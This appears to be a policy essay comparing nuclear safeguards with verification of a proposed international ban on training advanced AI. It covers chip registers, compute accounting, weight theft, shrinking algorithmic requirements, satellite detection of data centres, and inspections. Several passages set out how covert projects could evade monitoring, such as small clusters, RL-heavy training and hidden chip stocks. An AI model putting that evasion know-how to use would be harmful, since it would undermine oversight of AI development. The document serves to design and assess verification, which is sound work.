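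Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators. If they accept one false alarm in twenty years, they can raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A loss would have to be twice as large, about 263 kg, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering that alarm. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports a similar figure of 246 kg, which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated for Rokkasho in 1990. Both figures assume one stocktaking a year. On that assumption, someone who took 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an operator who took nothing.

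Discrepancies of this size do occur. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the shortfall had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Powder had been sticking to the equipment since the factory opened, but the instruments that measured it in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out that somebody had taken a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the shortfall to below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The nuclear accounting staff noticed first, in March 2005, eight months after the leak began.

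The people who designed the inspections at Rokkasho knew about this weakness. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that measurement alone could never reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial-scale plant. The agency therefore also installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, shared an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities, and arranged to verify the material inside the process about every ten days. Together these checks test whether the operator is running the plant as declared. Lyman is less satisfied, and suspects that the agency stopped publishing one measure of what its accounting could detect because the figures were embarrassing.

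Nuclear inspectors cannot account for every gram of material at a large plant, though critics of an AI ban sometimes assume they can. An AI inspectorate could also tolerate some error if it had other checks. But stolen model weights can be copied, whereas someone who steals 80 kg of plutonium has enough for perhaps 10 to 20 bombs and has to steal again to build more.

### Counting chips

Chips are the AI input that most resembles uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think AI and nuclear weapons differ more than they resemble each other, but grant that a bomb and a large language model both need finite physical inputs. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, and a correct count leaves none unaccounted for.

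Under the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites and to register its chips by type, number and location. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. Some of the clauses block tricks that nuclear inspectors know. The IAEA's list of ways to hide stolen material includes overstating waste and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. The MIRI draft treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it forbids parties from rotating small groups of chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

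The figure of 16 comes from a calculation of how long training would take. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations a second in sixteen-bit arithmetic and works about twice as fast in eight-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Scher and colleagues assume eight-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their maximum speed. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, in 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP, where it prohibits training altogether, in two years. In sixteen-bit arithmetic both times would double. A group that stayed below the cluster limit could therefore break the approval rule in a week or two, but would need years to break the prohibition.

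The limit of 16 is also a compromise, because authorities would find it harder to detect smaller clusters. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even this limit would be challenging to enforce, but say the parties might have to lower it to eight.

If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, the missing thousand could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to aim for zero error in its count, as the nuclear agency expects when it counts fuel rods.

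The inventory also has to specify which chips to count. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft adds up the computing capacity of any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's computing speed at sixteen-bit precision. A room with a hundred of them would need monitoring, unlike a household with one or two. Uranium inspectors have no equivalent problem, because highly enriched uranium is not a consumer product.

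Hidden chips lose their usefulness much faster than hidden fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material that a state hid in 1970 is still usable. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years before they wear out or newer chips outperform them. The owner of a hidden stock therefore has to keep replacing its chips to maintain its value, which makes controls on the supply of new chips more effective.

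### Telling permitted from prohibited use

An inspector who counts a site's chips can work out how much computation it could do, but not what the computation is for. Uranium's enrichment level is better evidence of its intended use. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, the International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. These levels are an imperfect guide to danger, because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90. But the level is a single number, and laboratories in two hostile countries would get the same result from the same sample.

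Japan is building the Rokkasho plant to reprocess spent fuel for its power stations, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero therefore overstate the divide between peaceful and military nuclear technology when they describe reprocessing as unique to bomb-making, with no peaceful purpose. They are right, though, that peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI. A system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist design a nerve agent without modification.

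A cluster of AI chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon, and the hardware looks the same afterwards. The closest equivalent to uranium's enrichment level is the traffic between chips, which is much heavier when training a large model than when running a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which inspectors can check, so that the chips can run existing models but cannot practically train a large new one together. The draft also allows cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

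Changes in how developers train models weaken the traffic test. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model produces many attempts at a task, and software adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. While the model produces attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers, and separate groups of chips need to exchange little data. The more of its computation a developer puts into this stage, the harder the training is for inspectors to detect.

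Permitted use could also undermine the ban directly. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR's later findings about AI speeding up research at Anthropic weaken that judgement. A site that only runs old models and passes every check on training could still use them to find better algorithms. To detect this, inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, including customers' private work, which is much more intrusive than checking cables.

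### Copying and releasing model weights

Material accounting detects missing nuclear material by comparing a facility's closing stock with its opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". If a thief copied a laboratory's model weights, this method would not detect the theft, because the original would stay in place and the difference would be zero.

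Copying is also quick. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B take up about 60 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in eight minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single consumer hard drive. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a large mug and is just as easy to carry, but it makes only one bomb, or perhaps two, whereas any number of people can use a stolen file and pass on copies.

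A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little more on new data. Police who recover stolen plutonium can weigh it to confirm that they have all of it, but they could seize every known copy of the weights and still not know whether another existed.

Scher and colleagues accept this in the MIRI draft. They count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to stop people using the ones with public weights. They rely instead on limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP, but the cluster limit does little to enforce this. A small group could start from a published model and reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days on sixteen H100s. It would be breaking the law from the eighth day, when it passed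 10²² FLOP without approval, but nobody would be monitoring its hardware.

Running the copies still takes chips. One H100 has enough memory to run gpt-oss-120B. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. They could run a very large model, though not for many users at once. Chip controls can limit how many copies run and how fast, which helps much more if the danger comes from millions of copies working together than if a single copy is dangerous.

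Companies can still protect weights that they have not published. One method, similar to the detectors at the exits of a nuclear plant, is to limit how much data can leave the building. Over a link of one megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to transfer, while a written answer of a few kilobytes would take a fraction of a second. This method suits a research site better than a service with millions of users, whose ordinary traffic could hide a slow leak.

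Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments may be able to control who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping the spread or misuse of a finished model will be nearly impossible. This supports the MIRI draft's approach of trying to stop dangerous models before anybody trains them. It also means a single failure could be permanent. If a state secretly trained a dangerous model and its weights leaked, closing the site would not undo the damage. By contrast, dismantling a secret enrichment plant and removing its uranium ends that route to a bomb.

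### Algorithms and the shrinking chip limit

Algorithms are ideas, and they keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. If this continued under a ban, the limit of 16 chips would soon allow much more than its drafters intended. The table shows how this would affect a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the limit takes effect.

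| Years later | FLOP for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Equally strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 of a chip |

After three years, a training run that originally took two years would take about 27 days. To keep it at two years, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 0.6 of an H100, the equivalent of three or four of the gaming cards from 2022. A little over a year later, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP and no longer need approval. Scher and colleagues also warn more generally that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider it undesirable to monitor those computers even if governments could.

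The calculation concerns the level of ability that training with 10²⁴ FLOP achieves at the start, so it does not show that someone could build ASI at home in three years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used slightly more compute than that. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold because they expected models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms. The table measures how fast that safety margin shrinks.

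The rate at which the computing power needed for a given AI capability shrinks is not well known. Ho and colleagues estimate that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every 14 months, work that once took sixteen H100s two years would take them about four months three years later. If it halves every five months, the same work would take them five days.

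Later evidence is mixed. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, which would cut the two years to 11 days. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic also suggests that a threefold rate may now be too low, although METR measured what the models could do, not the computation behind them. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in late 2025 that much of the past saving depended on scale, with newer methods saving far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If this is right, threefold a year is too high for a group with only sixteen chips. Such a group could make up some of the difference by starting from published weights or by training on text written by a stronger model.

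Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during a ban would immediately shorten the two years to about 100 days. If its discoverers kept it secret, the other parties would have no reason to lower the limit.

All these rates come from an industry that spends heavily on research, and a ban would slow that research. How long the chip limit lasts therefore depends on how effectively the draft restricts research.

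### The nuclear precedent of the centrifuge

Nuclear controls have survived one large gain in enrichment efficiency. The first big American enrichment plants were housed in some of the largest buildings in the world and used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards, later did the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity. A diffusion plant would draw about 1.5 megawatts to produce one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year, while modern centrifuges would draw about 30 kilowatts, roughly what sixteen H100s use with their servers and cooling.

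Centrifuges made enrichment much easier to hide, and Iran put a plant inside a mountain at Fordow. But a state with centrifuges still has to obtain several tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb, and ends up with about 25 kg of uranium-235 that inspectors can look for. In the 1990s the American analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that a skilled weapon designer would need only an eighth of the IAEA's "significant quantities" to make a bomb. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, AI developers would achieve an eightfold saving in less than two years and match the centrifuge's fiftyfold saving in about three and a half.

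Nobody knows how efficient AI algorithms could become. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that far more efficient algorithms are possible. They also worry that some methods outside deep learning, the approach behind all of today's leading models, might need few or no specialised chips. Bans on nuclear weapons have not faced a similar problem, because nuclear weapons require fissile material.

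### How long training will need large clusters

Supporters of chip controls can reply that frontier training still takes thousands of chips. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would need about 13,000 H100s to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, on the same assumptions about precision and speed. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The table gives the time until 1,000 chips, and then 100, could complete the same run in 90 days.

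| Yearly fall in computation needed | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Threefold | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
| Fourfold | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |

So the reply is sound today and would remain so for about two years at the threefold rate, even if the ban did not slow research. After that it becomes doubtful, and within about five years it fails for a run of this size. A government could shorten these periods by letting the run continue for a year instead of 90 days. It would then need only about 3,200 chips at the start, and 1,000 would be enough after one more year.

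The periods would be longer if ASI needed much more computation than the models of 2025. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms, a hundred times as much, each figure in the threefold row would rise by about 4.2 years. The periods would be longer still if restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress. If algorithms stopped improving, the requirement would stay at 13,000 chips, and an AI ban would have something close to the fixed quantity that nuclear inspectors rely on.

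Developers can spread one training run across chips at several sites, though the slower connections between sites usually make training less efficient. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research that would make such training easier. Inspectors who found several small sites would then have to show that they were connected, and each site might look ordinary by itself.

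## Finding undeclared nuclear sites and undeclared AI projects

An inspectorate has to check that operators use declared sites as they said they would and look for sites that nobody declared. Nuclear inspectors call the first task verifying the correctness of a state's declaration and the second verifying its completeness. Material accounting, seals and cameras help to establish correctness but do little to establish completeness, because inspectors can use them only at sites they know about.

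Governments that cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have mostly avoided the sites that inspectors watch. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the inspections that the NPT requires. But it cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while party to the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The most advanced of these programmes usually relied on secret facilities.

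### Iraq's secret enrichment programme

Iraq was an early member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its main method used large electromagnets to separate the two types of uranium atom. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War, then abandoned the method as inefficient.

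Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. They confirmed that the material Iraq had declared was in place but missed the secret work. The programme came to light only in 1991, after a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq and the UN Security Council had ordered it to disarm. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the magnets. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying them away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July, about nine years after it began.

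The inspectors had followed their rules, which covered declared material at declared places. Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators drew the rules so narrowly around 1970. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also believed that inspectors had no good tools for finding hidden sites and that governments would not accept wider access. Baker warns that the experts offering these explanations cite little evidence. Iraq disproved the assumption about intelligence agencies, and advances in technology had weakened some of the others.

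### The Additional Protocol of 1997

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that supplement a state's existing inspection agreement. It widened what states have to declare, where inspectors can go and what they can do there.

Under the older agreements, states declared facilities that held nuclear material. The Additional Protocol also requires them to declare uranium mines, closed-down facilities, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site, including the kind that Iraq had used. These declarations are useful even if a government lies in them, because the omission is itself a breach. Under the older agreements, a government whose undeclared centrifuge workshop was found by an inspector might have replied that it had no obligation to declare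 it.

Inspectors can visit the declared places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, for instance at a neighbouring location.

Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories then search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their composition. Enrichment and reprocessing release such particles, which are hard to remove completely, so a sample can reveal work that stopped years earlier. But the origin of the particles can be disputed. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand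 equipment from abroad. The agency later judged that its evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the particles.

According to Baker, inspections under the protocol have had no known major failure, but they have rarely been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, though it denies having sought a weapon. Inspectors used their wider rights to take samples at three suspected sites there, and at all three they found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Other governments had given them tips about at least some of the sites.

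Even with the protocol, the IAEA could not reliably find secret sites by itself. It has no spies, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable. The agency adds credibility, because other governments are more likely to believe an international inspector than a rival's spies. It also takes time to reach conclusions. In 2021 the protocol was in force in 132 states with full inspection agreements, and for 60 of them the agency was still evaluating whether any undeclared material or activities existed.

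### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Inspectors reached the site in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction. Iran later told the agency that its centrifuge programme had started in 1985, so the programme had stayed hidden for 17 years. Construction at Natanz, however, had begun only a year or two before the announcement.

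Iran argued that it had been free to build the plant in secret. Its inspection agreement at the time required it to declare a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had broken the agreement in other ways, including by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium, but its argument about the plant was serious. An AI agreement could avoid this gap by requiring states to declare a data centre when construction starts.

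In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in a short letter four days earlier. Iran said the project began in 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site in 2006 and some earlier activity. The plant had stayed secret from the public for two or three years, or longer if the earlier activity was part of the project.

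Western intelligence agencies had known about Fordow for some time before the announcement. Governments may delay such a disclosure to gather more evidence, protect a source or choose a better diplomatic moment. If an AI agreement relied on national intelligence, one party might similarly know of another's secret cluster for months before telling anyone else.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat to develop biological weapons. Officially, it was a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and some of them did real medical work.

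A sign of the wider Soviet programme appeared in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the official account plausible, and nobody could inspect the laboratory to settle the matter.

Biopreparat remained hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Biopreparat is in some ways a closer precedent for a covert AI project than the Iraqi or Iranian nuclear programmes, because its laboratories had lawful uses, the harmful work resembled the harmless work, and outsiders could learn little from the size of the buildings.

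| Programme | Secret work began | What revealed it | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | About 1982 | Defeat in war, a defector and new inspections | About 9 |
| Iran, centrifuges and Natanz | 1985 | An exile group | 17 (1 or 2 for the site) |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | Western intelligence | 2 or 3 |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1973 or 1974 | A defector | About 15 |

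Routine inspections exposed none of these programmes. Discovery took years, but so does building a bomb, and outsiders found each of the three nuclear programmes before it had produced one. A covert AI project could move much faster. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, in about four months. If an AI inspectorate took as long to find the project as it took to discover Fordow, it would arrive long after the training had finished.

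### The size of data centre that outsiders can find

The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for registering chip clusters. Governments would find most of the clusters within their own borders by ordinary legal means. They could study sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, send police to suspicious addresses and require owners to report their clusters. Foreign inspectors would observe the process. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large sites within days or weeks, although moving the chips would take longer.

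These tools work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but they are of little use if the government itself is hiding the chips, since it controls the police and the records. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own search, and they would rely on foreign intelligence and inspections to guard against that.

How easily foreign agencies could find an undeclared AI project depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues judge that detection would range from easy at 100,000 H100s to difficult below 100, but they give no probabilities.

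*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group concerned with threats to humanity, examines in more detail which features distinguish data centres of different sizes from ordinary buildings. The most useful feature is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual enough to notice in satellite images.

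Smaller data centres are harder to identify from their cooling equipment or electricity records. At 1,000 H100 chips, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. At 100, it resembles the ordinary air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other commercial customers use about as much power as the smaller sites.

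| H100s | Approximate power | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Easy to find | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Probably findable | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | Hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Difficult | No distinctive outward sign |

The best experimental evidence comes from software by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. With so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the test does not show exactly where detection starts to fail. An intelligence agency with better images and other sources might do better. Koopmanschap and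 Barten cannot rule out that a government making a deliberate effort could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

Power consumption will become a weaker clue as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and the yearly improvement in computation per watt at about 1.6-fold. At that rate, work that needs a 10-megawatt cluster today would need about one megawatt in five years, within the range where Clymer's software failed. The MIRI draft would slow this trend by banning the design of more efficient AI chips.

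### From public maps to a full inventory

Campaigners tend to describe the search as easier than this. Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that satellites can easily track the data centres behind powerful AI. He cites the Federation of American Scientists, an American research organisation that used freely available images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* supports a narrower claim. It recommends satellite images as one method among several, partly because company publications alone don't reliably show what companies have built. Miotti himself expects the resources needed for superintelligence to shrink, perhaps within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible.

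Following a known site is also easier than finding an unknown one. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public map of large data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment makes such sites discoverable, and that analysts can estimate their capacity by comparing images with building permits and hardware specifications. These analysts usually have a lead before they look at the images. Epoch AI's sources include company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, but a covert project would make no announcements.

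The map is also incomplete, covering sites that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A broader search could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public information. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity. A 100-megawatt site could run more than 75,000 H100s, so public researchers may be missing clusters well above the minimum size that satellites can recognise. Even when they know a site well, they may be unable to tell which AI company is renting the chips.

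Sales records fill part of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

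The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would search for giant data centres and check customer records from NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

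The remaining 1.5 per cent would still matter, because it is about 300,000 chips on Epoch AI's count. If they matched the H100 and one government had them all in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. This is a worst case, since missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners. The danger therefore depends on who holds the missing chips as well as how many there are.

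In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This argument is reasonable for a plan that lets monitored development continue, because the open projects would stay ahead. It does not apply to the MIRI draft, which stops the open projects, so a covert project could slowly catch up with them.

The supply of new chips is more reassuring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments track every chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement begins. Any chips they miss will gradually lose value. Tracking is feasible because only a few companies make the necessary components, whereas uranium is widespread.

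None of these estimates gives the chance of finding a covert data centre within a month or a year, or how long finding one would probably take. *How to Catch a GPU* describes which sites stand out, and the Plan A figure is a share of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban, including a group aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Governments considering a treaty would want estimates of detection time, since they may have only weeks to stop a training run.

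### Checking what chips compute

An inspector who seals a store of uranium can return months later, find the seal intact and conclude that nobody has used the material. A uranium store can do its job while shut, but a data centre is valuable only while it is running. The nearest equivalent is the MIRI draft's rule that operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the most dependable measure at known sites, but it means giving up the benefits of those chips.

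To let the chips run, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. Under the MIRI draft, the operator first declares which programs ran, on which chips and for how long. Inspectors confirm, on site and through tamper-proof cameras, that the hardware matches the register. They also compare metered electricity use, heat and network traffic with the levels expected from the declared work.

Inspectors can then rerun part of the work. For a training run, the operator keeps the program, the data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An inspector picks one interval at random and repeats the computation from the weights saved at its start. If the declaration was false, the result should not match the next saved copy.

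Random selection limits the number of reruns needed. If an operator has falsified 1 per cent of the declared intervals and a rerun always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one after *n* reruns is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at 299 reruns. The number of reruns needed is almost the same for ten thousand declared intervals as for a million, so a small cluster could check a large site. The IAEA uses the same principle when it measures a random sample of containers.

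A rerun checks only the work that the operator declared. To detect undeclared work, inspectors also have to add up all the declared computation and compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. As at plutonium plants, a small percentage error in a large total could hide a prohibited amount. Ten thousand H100s at half their maximum speed perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a 4 per cent gap in the monthly account could hide a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the account would have to balance to within 0.4 per cent. Chips often run below their maximum speed for innocent reasons, such as waiting for data, so inspectors would have to estimate the normal level very precisely.

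Comparing results is also imprecise, because chips round their calculations and the same program can give slightly different answers when operations finish in a different order. Inspectors need a tolerance wide enough to allow for honest differences but narrow enough to expose false claims. Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions to this and other technical problems.

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question by taking a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 and allowed the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missiles. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test, because methods for examining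 the inside of a model do not yet give results that experts would generally accept.

This objection is strong against a ban defined by what a model can do, such as the Ban ASI Act, but weaker against the MIRI draft's limit on training computation, which can be checked directly with meters and reruns.

Secrecy makes all these checks harder. Measuring uranium reveals few secrets, because uranium from one country is much like uranium from another. But the program, data and weights that an AI inspector needs may be among a company's most valuable secrets, and a military data centre may hold state secrets too. The MIRI draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might see this as unfair.

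A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but also exposes more secrets. Limiting that exposure leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access. Better analytical tools help inspectors detect violations, but also help them infer things they were never meant to learn.

Arms inspectors have solved this problem before. Under New START, Russia opened the front of a missile but placed a soft cover over the warheads, so American inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The equivalent for AI would be a computer that both sides had examined and trusted, which would rerun secret work and report only whether the declaration was true. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) propose a shared data centre of this kind and special monitoring hardware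 at the inspected sites. They think governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one party demand a prompt visit to a place that another party has not declared. The MIRI draft bases its version on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any site on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may still protect secrets unrelated to the accusation, for instance by covering equipment.

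No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may reveal what its spies know, prompt a request in return and be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The right to request inspections may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can show how many. An AI agreement that depended on challenge inspections would need parties willing to request them.

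A state's refusal to allow an inspection can also be informative. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The following year the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA reported the case to the UN Security Council without having seen either site. As Baker explains, the agency can report a state because it is unable to verify that the state is complying, without proving that the state is building a weapon.

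Inspectors can find less evidence on chips than at nuclear sites. Scientists could use the samples from North Korea to reconstruct work from earlier years because reprocessing leaves chemical and radioactive traces. A chip carries no comparable trace of the programs it ran last month, so the register of chips has to serve much of the purpose that environmental sampling serves for the IAEA. An inspector could still establish that an undeclared cluster existed, which would violate the MIRI draft whatever its owner had used it for.

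### Whistleblowers

Insiders exposed Biopreparat and helped to expose Iraq's programme, and they can report an AI project of any size. The MIRI draft would protect and reward whistleblowers and maintain secure channels for their reports. Interviews with researchers would supplement these reports. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

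Under simple assumptions, someone is likely to report a large secret project. If 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. With 1,000 people, the chance rises above 99 per cent.

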